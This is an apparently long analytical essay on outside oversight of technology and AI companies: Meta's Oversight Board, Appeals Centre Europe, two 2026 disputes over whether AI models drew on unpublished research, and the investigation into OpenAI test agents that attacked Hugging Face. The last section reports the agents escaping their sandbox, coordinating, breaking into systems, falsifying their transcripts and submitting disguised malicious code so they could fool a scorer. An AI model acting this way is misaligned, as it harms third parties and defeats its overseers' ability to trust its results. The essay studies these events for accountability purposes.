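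The board upheld the suspension in May 2021 but objected that Facebook had set no end date. It also asked the company to publish cross-check's error rates. Facebook replied that this wasn't feasible and that it used the system for only a small number of decisions. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The article drew on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. The board then complained publicly that Facebook had not been fully open with it, and the company accepted that its remark about a small number of decisions could mislead.

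The board had already heard of cross-check before a whistleblower, according to the five-year review, revealed its existence. But the board didn't know how big the programme was or how badly Facebook ran it. Posts that broke the rules could stay up for days, and sometimes for weeks or months, while they waited for extra review, so the most influential users could spread them when they were attracting the most attention. Meta later admitted to the board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement.

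Once the board knew what to ask, it was effective. It investigated the programme and made 32 recommendations. Meta changed how it chose users for the list and reported that resolution time for 90% of the tasks in the review queues fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. Meta reported these figures itself, so they have the same weakness as its earlier statements about cross-check.

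The board could order Meta to restore a post, but it couldn't search Meta's files. It learned the scale of cross-check because an employee broke Meta's confidentiality rules, as Blake Lemoine broke Google's when he published his LaMDA transcripts. The board later asked Meta to publish the data it uses to check the accuracy of its enforcement against violent speech, but Meta didn't provide it. In 2025, the board wrote that it never gets "as much access or influence as it would like."

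### Where the board's authority stops

Meta's Oversight Board has binding power over decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In 2026 it also began a trial of reviewing account bans, which had long frustrated users. In June it issued its first ruling on bans and called for clearer information and a fair appeals process, according to MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

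Meta also writes the rules that the board applies. In January 2025 the company cut fact-checking and loosened its limits on what people may say about topics such as immigration and gender identity. Three months later the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" (Reuters, *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). The board urged Meta to assess the harm the changes might do, but could not reverse them. It has some protection against rule changes that suit Meta, because it also judges posts against the company's human rights commitments and can overturn a decision that follows Meta's rules.

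The board can rule on AI output only if someone has posted it. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the board decided its first case about an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement in the second half of 2025. In June 2026 it ruled on a sexualised AI video and asked Meta to make such videos easier for ordinary people to report, as Moon (2026) describes in *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*. The two deepfake rulings followed in September. In the councillor case, one minority of members argued for removing the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice.

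The board cannot issue a binding ruling on dangerous advice that a Meta chatbot gives a teenager in a private conversation, and no one can ask it to decide whether a new Meta model is safe to release. It can only publish research and recommendations on these subjects. In May 2026 it announced a study of how companies should govern chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds, which the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) describes as guidance for the industry. In July it reported that popular language models, including Meta's, refused requests to criticize repressive governments more than twice as often as requests to criticize more democratic ones. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) notes that the board also tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI.

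The board would like a larger role. In *What We're Working on Next*, co-chair Carozza (2026) promised to press for safeguards in the design of language models and AI agents. Carozza also spoke of "really preliminary" talks with other companies, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*. Several clients would make the board less dependent on Meta, and Schuett and colleagues add that it could build up expertise and spread its costs. But the board can't simply accept new clients, and by spring 2026 Meta had declined to move forward with the plan, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, which cites Engadget.

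### Why one board broke up and the other lasted

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier divide the design of an ethics board into five choices. Axon and Meta differed on all of them.

| Design choice | Axon's board, 2018–2022 | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise on products before launch | Decide disputes about posts; advise on rules and systems |
| Legal structure | An advisory group attached to the company | A separate company that a trust funds |
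| Members | Axon's directors appointed the first ones | The board proposes new members; trustees appoint them |
| Decisions | A majority vote, which Axon could ignore | A majority vote, binding on posts only |
| Resources | Small fees, two official meetings a year and help from the Policing Project | Funding for several years, well-paid part-time members and a data team |

The two boards' histories probably differ more because of what each company asked its board to judge than because Meta's board had binding power and Axon's didn't. Axon's board gave opinions on whether the company should build particular products, one of which was an idea its chief executive had promoted for years. Meta gave up control over individual posts, and no single post matters much to its revenue. It kept the final decision on its rules, ranking systems and AI products, as Axon did on its own products. If Meta's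 board had voted on whether the company could launch a chatbot, the two boards' histories might have been more similar.

Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose a board with legally binding powers, because it would take power away from them. Companies therefore have a reason to grant binding power mainly over decisions they don't mind giving up. A company can truthfully call its board's rulings binding even if the board has no authority over the questions that most worry outsiders. Anyone assessing such a board should first check which questions it may decide.

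The boards' structures also affected how members could protest. Members of Axon's board had little money at stake and no separate organisation to protect, so they lost little by resigning publicly, which embarrassed Axon. Schuett and colleagues list resignation among the ways a board without legal power can put pressure on a company. But it works only once, and it removes the critics. Members of Meta's board have more to lose by leaving and better reasons to stay, since they can publish their objections and rule against Meta again the next month. When Meta changed its rules in January 2025, the board objected in public and kept hearing cases.

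Axon's board had the more relevant job, since it reviewed risky products before anyone used them. Meta's board is better protected from the company's founder. To judge a serious dispute about a frontier AI model, an outside reviewer would need both that job and that protection, along with the right to see internal evidence. Neither board had that right.

### Europe's certified dispute bodies

The European Union has tried to take the choice of reviewer away from the platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, a user who disagrees with a platform's decision can take the dispute to any suitable body that a national regulator has certified as independent. The platform must engage with that body in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow its ruling.

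One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. A grant from the Oversight Board's trust helped to launch it, so some of its first money came indirectly from Meta. It now charges platforms a fee for each case, while users pay nothing. Because the complainant chooses the body and the platform pays, a body that wants more business has a reason to favour users, which certification is supposed to guard against. Commercial research review boards have the opposite problem, because their clients can leave if the reviewers are too strict.

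The Centre asks the platform for the disputed post or, if the platform has suspended an account, the last post that led to the suspension. Its staff then judge whether the platform followed its own rules, with reference to human rights. If the platform doesn't send the material within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour without reviewing the case. If the disputed content is still online, the Centre may instead review it through the user's link.

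Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and the Centre made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

| Outcome, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the material and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the material and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
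| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of these decisions, but most of those wins don't show who was right, because the Centre never saw the material. When it did see the material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove posts and 63% of decisions to leave them up. These rates don't measure how often platforms make mistakes in general either, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. Three groups that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre could review, and it sided with them 68% of the time.

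In one year the Centre reviewed the material in 2,907 disputes, about 45 times the number of decisions Meta's board issued in 2024. A European user therefore has a much better chance of getting a reasoned answer from the Centre than from the Oversight Board. But the Centre has the same difficulty with evidence. It received more than 4,600 eligible complaints about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta sent the relevant material in fewer than 100 of them. Across all platforms, the Centre overturned only 35% of the suspensions it could review. Platforms may find it easier to produce evidence when their case is strong, so this low rate doesn't show that the suspensions it couldn't review were justified.

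Winning a case also doesn't mean that the platform will act. RTÉ reported that by the end of August 2025, TikTok had told the Centre what it would do in 20 cases it had lost, and had complied in half of them. As far as the Centre knew, platforms carried out only a handful of its decisions on the campaign groups' complaints. They rejected the rest or didn't reply.

In March 2026 a media charity complained about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to fake a newsreader's words about Russian missile strikes. The Centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April.

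## Two 2026 disputes over whether a model drew on unpublished research

Appeals Centre Europe could sometimes still view a disputed post through the user's link when the platform sent it nothing. Outsiders had no such alternative in two disputes from September 2026. In both, researchers had typed unpublished work into an AI company's product, and the company then announced a closely related result by its own model. Checking whether the model had benefited from their work depends largely on training data, prompts and logs that only the company holds.

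### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B ask for a proof that blowup never happens, while C and D ask for an example of blowup and allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

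Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent most of a year on forced blowups. With help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, they were extending a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. On 15 August they obtained a forced blowup for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. A week later they had verified it in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof, but had not yet published it.

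OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's timeline. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours later, a group of some 10,000 AI agents had found a forced blowup for Navier–Stokes.

Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI started after hearing a rumour, which OpenAI says it only later connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge. They disagree about what else it knew. Buckmaster doubts that anyone would arrive at forced blowups within days from the problem statement alone, because he knew of almost nobody else working on them. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* quotes him as writing that hearing the word "forced" was "a bright red flag". OpenAI answers that it gave all four official versions of the problem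 to separate groups of agents, so some would have been looking for forced blowups without any tip about the method. That is a good answer if the prompts and their dates confirm it.

Buckmaster also raised the possibility that the model had learned from the pair's drafts, all of which they had put into Codex. He says that in a call on 6 September, OpenAI staff told him the model didn't look up user data, but they didn't answer when he asked again about training. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything."

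The rest of his complaint is about OpenAI's conduct on the calls. He says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice asked that Alpöge be removed as an author, and that when he threatened to go public, he was asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says it had offered a joint announcement that recognised the pair's priority. A recording of the calls might settle the dispute over conduct, but it wouldn't show what was in the training data.

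### How OpenAI's denial changed

In its post of 8 September, OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a more certain statement, made by the next evening, that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, "including training".

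The two statements can both be true, because the later one is much narrower and covers only Buckmaster's prompts in one product since early July. That period includes the August breakthrough, the most valuable material, but may leave out earlier drafts. The later statement doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. OpenAI may have looked up Buckmaster's account overnight and found that its training system excluded his data, but the quoted sentence doesn't explain why the company became more confident.

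OpenAI's post doesn't identify who checked the records or how. The named people who have vouched for the company include Bubeck and Mark Chen, its chief research officer. Chen told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web. Bubeck and Chen both have a stake in the result. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts and, later, the proof. The prompts could help show whether staff had suggested the method, but not what the model had learned in training.

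Buckmaster's account of the calls is another reason to want the prompts. He says OpenAI staff first told him that the model had received only the problem statement, then corrected themselves as colleagues sent in details. OpenAI's post matches the corrected version. It says staff also gave the agents easier problems, moved more agents to Navier–Stokes after some had solved a version of Euler, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing details that make the model look less independent, but the first description left out a good deal of human help.

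Even if OpenAI never saw a draft, the rumour had consequences. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising research directions, because a rumour is enough to set off a huge AI effort on the same problem.

### Anthropic and the enzyme system

Anthropic announced on 23 September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists." The enzymes occur in viruses that infect bacteria, beside a repeating pattern of DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that around 950 agents searched a massive DNA database. The enzymes' function was still unknown.

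Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had been studying the same system for four years. *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reports that his team had often used Claude in that work and had given it important findings. He suspected that Anthropic's discovery had drawn on those findings, and called the result "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). But he did not allege deliberate copying, and he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

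Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. The reply appeared in a New York Times story that The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If true, it rules out training on the Copenhagen team's conversations and the biologists reading them. It doesn't address the explanation Mestre found more likely, that Anthropic's scientists may have steered the agents towards these enzymes using ideas from a conference or a colleague. The agents' instructions would show how much the scientists steered them.

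The barrier between the biologists and the transcripts also needs explaining. Anthropic wrote that it had built "a single team" to do everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. People who train a model often handle its training data, so an outsider would want to know which data this team could open and what stopped it from opening the rest. The team's structure is not evidence that anyone broke the rules.

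Anthropic's denial is broader than either of OpenAI's, but its confidence doesn't make it more believable. It is riskier, because a single user transcript in Claude's training data would disprove it. OpenAI's admission that it could not rule out some influence was against its interest, which makes it more credible than a routine denial, but it leaves almost every possibility open. In both disputes, the company is describing its own records. Neither the public evidence nor the denials establish whether either model learned from the unpublished work.

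### What each kind of record could prove

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training cut-off date | The model did not learn in training from anything written later | Whether it met the work afterwards, in a prompt or a web search |
| Access logs | Which employees or agents opened a user's conversations | Training in bulk, for which nobody has to open a conversation |
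| Search of the training data | A passage from a draft was there | Reworded passages, and whether the passage made any difference |
| Prompts and agents' messages | What people suggested, and when the agents first tried the method | Where an idea came from if the model produced it unprompted |
| Dated drafts | What the researchers had found, and when | Whether anyone else saw it |

A cut-off date is usually the simplest of these to check, but it is harder to check in the OpenAI case. The company began training the model on 28 August, 13 days after Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough, and was still training it while the agents worked. It also switched the agents to a newer version partway through. An examiner would therefore need the date of the latest training data for each version. In the enzyme dispute, the research spanned four years, so even an early cut-off might not exclude all of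 the Copenhagen team's conversations with Claude.

An examiner could search the training data for unusual sentences or formulas from a dated draft. A match would prove that the model had been exposed to the draft, but not that it needed the draft to find the proof. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that the model had not been exposed, because a company may filter, summarise or rewrite user data before training on it. The most direct test of whether the model needed the draft would be to train the same model again without it and see whether it still found the proof, but this would be extremely expensive.

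A cheaper experiment would be to give the problem to an older model whose training data ended before the drafts existed. Success would show that the drafts weren't necessary, but failure might only mean that the older model was less capable. The experiment would still be expensive for Navier–Stokes, since OpenAI estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

The agents' messages may be more useful. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million of them and could read a stored copy of the internet. An examiner could find where Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method first appears in the messages and check whether it followed a web search, a suggestion from staff or neither. Staff emails from around 1 September would show whether the rumour included the method or only the news that someone had succeeded.

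### How much a resemblance proves

The two proofs might resemble each other simply because both teams read the same papers. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. OpenAI points out that its agents' Euler result had no outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge's did. That makes it less likely that the agents copied that proof, but they could still have borrowed a general idea and used it differently.

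Some kinds of resemblance are much stronger evidence than others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model saw a draft. If the two arguments would share a general approach 90% of the time when the model had seen the draft and 60% of the time when it hadn't, finding a shared approach raises the probability only to about 14%. If they instead share an odd mistake, which would happen 20% of the time when the model had seen the draft and 0.1% of the time when it hadn't, the probability rises from 10% to about 96%.

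Resemblance is even weaker evidence for the enzymes, because two teams searching the same viral DNA can find the same genes without any contact. An examiner should compare details that the DNA doesn't determine, such as an arbitrary threshold, an invented name or an error in classifying one of the genes. Mapmakers used to add fake streets to catch people who copied their maps, and an accidental mistake in an unpublished draft can reveal copying in the same way.

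### What privacy does and doesn't prevent

Neither company can clear itself by publishing its users' conversations, which may contain medical questions, business plans and other people's unpublished research. Giving a complainant free access to them would create the kind of leak the complaint is about. OpenAI also has a commercial reason not to open its records to Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

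Removing names from user data protects people but makes the data harder to trace. A company that has done this may be unable to tell a researcher whether any of the text came from them, which may be why OpenAI first said it could not rule out some influence.

Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding the complainants' own records, because Buckmaster, Alpöge and Mestre could each consent to an examiner seeing their conversations, and the companies could state what happened to that data without exposing anyone else's. Live Science notes that it was unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex under a business agreement or as an individual customer, which may determine whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the drafts. Buckmaster and OpenAI could settle that by producing the contract and the account settings.

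### Who could examine the records

A journal could ask for the prompts and the agents' messages before accepting a paper, and have its referees compare the result with the researchers' dated drafts. But the journal has influence only while the company wants to publish there. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their results on their own websites, where they didn't need an editor's approval.

The integrity offices at New York University and the University of Copenhagen could confirm when their researchers wrote the drafts and interview the people involved. But they have no authority over an AI company's training data, and a university benefits when its own researcher gets the credit.

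An expert chosen by both sides would be a better examiner, probably working with a second person who understands how companies prepare training data. The two sides could agree on a few questions in advance. Did text from these accounts enter the training data of any version used? Did anyone on the project open the conversations? What did staff know about the method when they wrote the first prompts? The expert would sign a confidentiality agreement, then publish an answer of yes, no or "cannot tell" to each question and explain how they reached it. The company could redact other users' text, but not the answers.

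The expert would still depend on the company to produce complete records, as Meta's Oversight Board did when it asked about cross-check. As a precaution, company engineers could run the searches while the expert watches, and include passages known to be in the training data. If the search missed those passages, its failure to find the drafts would be only weak evidence that the drafts weren't in the data. The researchers would also have to hand over their complete, dated drafts, including any that showed they had reached a key idea later than they remembered.

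## OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack and the outside investigation

A few weeks before the Navier–Stokes dispute began, OpenAI let outsiders examine similar evidence, the messages and records of its own agents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran its own investigation and also invited in METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers, and a technical report by OpenAI both came out on 26 August.

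### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Each agent had a program to attack and worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to cut it off from the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

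ExploitGym's developers estimate that the task is impossible for 30–40% of the target programs, because the flaw that the agent has to use can't produce the required result. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and began working together. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began with login credentials that users had left exposed online.

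According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production "workers", the units that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't notice anything suspicious until 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

### The terms of the outside work

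The outside team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a contractor for METR. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched a list METR had already published of questions to ask after such an incident. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out three other topics on METR's list: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded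 the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR limited the harm from this very broad right by stating on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Some of the marked gaps are significant, such as missing context about how OpenAI trained and used the research model. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. Readers can therefore see roughly where something is missing, unlike in the research papers that Google's lawyers softened without marking the changes.

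OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR said in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It admitted that these concerns had affected its judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. But on the questions within the investigation's scope, it wrote that "we stand by our substantive claims and conclusions."

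Given this admission, the damaging findings that survived the editing are more believable than any mild wording around them, because METR had a reason to go easy on OpenAI. METR also has some reason to find loss of control, since it exists to study it. But OpenAI held the records and read the drafts, so it was well placed to challenge any exaggeration.

### How good was the evidence?

For its first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which recorded what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in. In its early drafts, METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts.

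To check whether its set of transcripts was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI also supplied the messages, so METR was checking one company record against another. But to hide some agents, a company would have had to remove them from both.

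The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. It could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. It also couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the attack.

METR also found that the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These were all small tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

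The weakest part of the investigation was how the transcripts were read. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than three people could read in six days, so METR gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second Sol agent review the case, and that agent suggested the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

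METR noticed no outright lies in Sol's analysis but wasn't confident it would have caught them. METR is surely right that an investigation this large would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. But using another developer's freely downloadable model instead of Sol, run on OpenAI's own computers, would have avoided this conflict of interest without sending confidential records to a competitor, though the analysis might have been worse.

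### Where the two reports differ

| | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July, including later activity against OpenAI's own systems | 26 June to 13 July, and mostly from 7 July |
| Main subject | How the agents got out, what they reached and what OpenAI will change | How the agents worked together and why they joined the attack |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own investigation, with outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine interviews |
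| Motive for the attack | To solve the test tasks | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked, in order to cheat |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

OpenAI's own report contains the facts most embarrassing to its staff. Agents began leaving each other notes in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent doing this, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out the server they were using. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents then found another flaw, and within a week they had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

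METR's chronology goes from 26 June to the outage on 4 July without mentioning the alarm in between. OpenAI disclosed a serious mistake that the outside investigators didn't report, and the disclosure is believable because it hurt the company.

OpenAI's explanation of the mistake is less satisfying. It wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board and its significance, yet staff had identified the board on 27 June. Both statements can be true if the news didn't reach those leaders, but an outsider would then want to know who was told and why the run continued. METR couldn't pursue this because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI concluded only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and said it was still reviewing how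 it handles such incidents.

The reports also explain the attack differently. In its introduction, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". It then says the agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. METR found that many of them were already confident that their task was impossible. They had worked out how to produce the correct final answer anyway, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answer.

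The behaviour is more worrying on METR's account. Developers need stronger barriers if a model breaks into a server to find a solution, but if it does so to produce a deceptive test result, they must also question how far they can trust its other results. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

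OpenAI's and METR's accounts don't contradict each other outright. In the cases METR saw, agents that planned to alter their records wrote about fooling the automated scorer and never about fooling people. OpenAI's report also has a chapter on lessons for alignment, which begins with reward hacking, the tendency of models to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. But someone who reads only the introduction to OpenAI's report will get the milder account.

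The two reports also disagree on a smaller point. METR wrote that on 10 July an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials, while OpenAI put the number at 14. They may have counted differently. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't reconcile the figures, and the mismatch is mild evidence that the two teams wrote separately.

Some of OpenAI's reassurances went largely untested. The company says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. METR thought one of these safeguards, a set of filters for hacking requests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but METR wasn't asked to examine this. In the introduction to its report, OpenAI says CrowdStrike helped "validate key findings", without listing which ones.

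At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs but doesn't know what. It may have been an automatic shutdown unrelated to the attack. If a person did it, an outsider would want to know what that person had noticed, because OpenAI says it first detected something suspicious a week later.

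### Was the investigation independent?

The argument that the investigation was not independent can rest almost entirely on the terms METR published. OpenAI decided whom to invite and which dates they could study, and it supplied all the records. It could also cut the text and decline to invite the same people next time. Refusing a fee only partly protected METR's independence, because a company that controls access has similar leverage. METR had reason to worry about losing future investigations, much as a commercial review board may worry about losing clients.

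The narrow scope probably did more harm than the redactions, because readers can see where text was removed but may not notice that a question was never investigated. One excluded question was whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. By October OpenAI was reviewing what its agents had done in recent months and notifying other organisations whose systems they had affected, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). NPR also reported that many people in AI safety wanted outside evaluators to have more access so they could investigate such incidents thoroughly.

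METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still going on, shared over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and let the team run far more analysis on the later visits than on the first. It also responded to criticism of its data by providing more. METR had no power to demand any of this, and without OpenAI's cooperation the public would have had only the company's own account of why the agents attacked.

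METR's defence is convincing, but only for its seven questions. The terms let METR publish an alarming account of the agents, which is the best public evidence of how they behaved, but prevented it from judging the company. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a finding on whether the staff who let the run continue in June acted reasonably, so a favourable reference to "the independent investigation" isn't evidence that they did. Some people have proposed compulsory investigations, which would take the choice of questions away from the company.

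### Three dismissals

About five weeks after the two reports came out, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

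Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied a week later in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied acting outside the mandates of their jobs and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The letter and their social media posts give a different reason for each dismissal.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the person reports being given | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
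| Balesni | The investigation, and an effort to get AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

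Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that it was related to safety concerns or speaking out. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It hasn't published details of the violations.

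The differences between the three cases give OpenAI's account some support. Wang's case had no obvious connection to METR, so a plan to punish people for helping the investigators wouldn't explain it. Companies also need rules about confidential information, especially when outsiders are examining unreleased models. The three people also have reasons to describe their conduct favourably. METR received Korbak's messages and might be able to say whether anything in them was improper, but it declined to comment, and it still depends on OpenAI for access.

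OpenAI's process is harder to defend. Privacy and security are good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal from the public, but they don't explain keeping them from the person being dismissed. Korbak says he was told the reason verbally, without details of what he had said or when, and received nothing in writing. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour about sharing a board-level memo, an allegation they say nobody had raised with them. If their account is accurate, they had no proper chance to answer the charges, which seriously undermines the credibility of the process even if every charge was true.

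As in Google's disputes with Gebru and Lemoine, a disagreement that touched on safety ended in a ruling about employee conduct. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) saw the dismissals as a sign of how risky self-policing is. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so this is an advocate's view. The dismissals don't show that OpenAI's report on the attack was wrong, and the three dismissed employees described the investigation as one of their proudest achievements.

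The dismissals could still make the next investigation worse. METR relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the data had been put together and to answer questions frankly. If employees think a colleague lost his job for talking to METR, they may answer only what they are asked, and an investigator has no way of noticing what they leave out. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because employees can't see them. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, following a similar move by Anthropic. OpenAI says the promise stands. Setting out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, as requested in the letter, would take little effort and make that access more useful.

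### The bodies that received the letter

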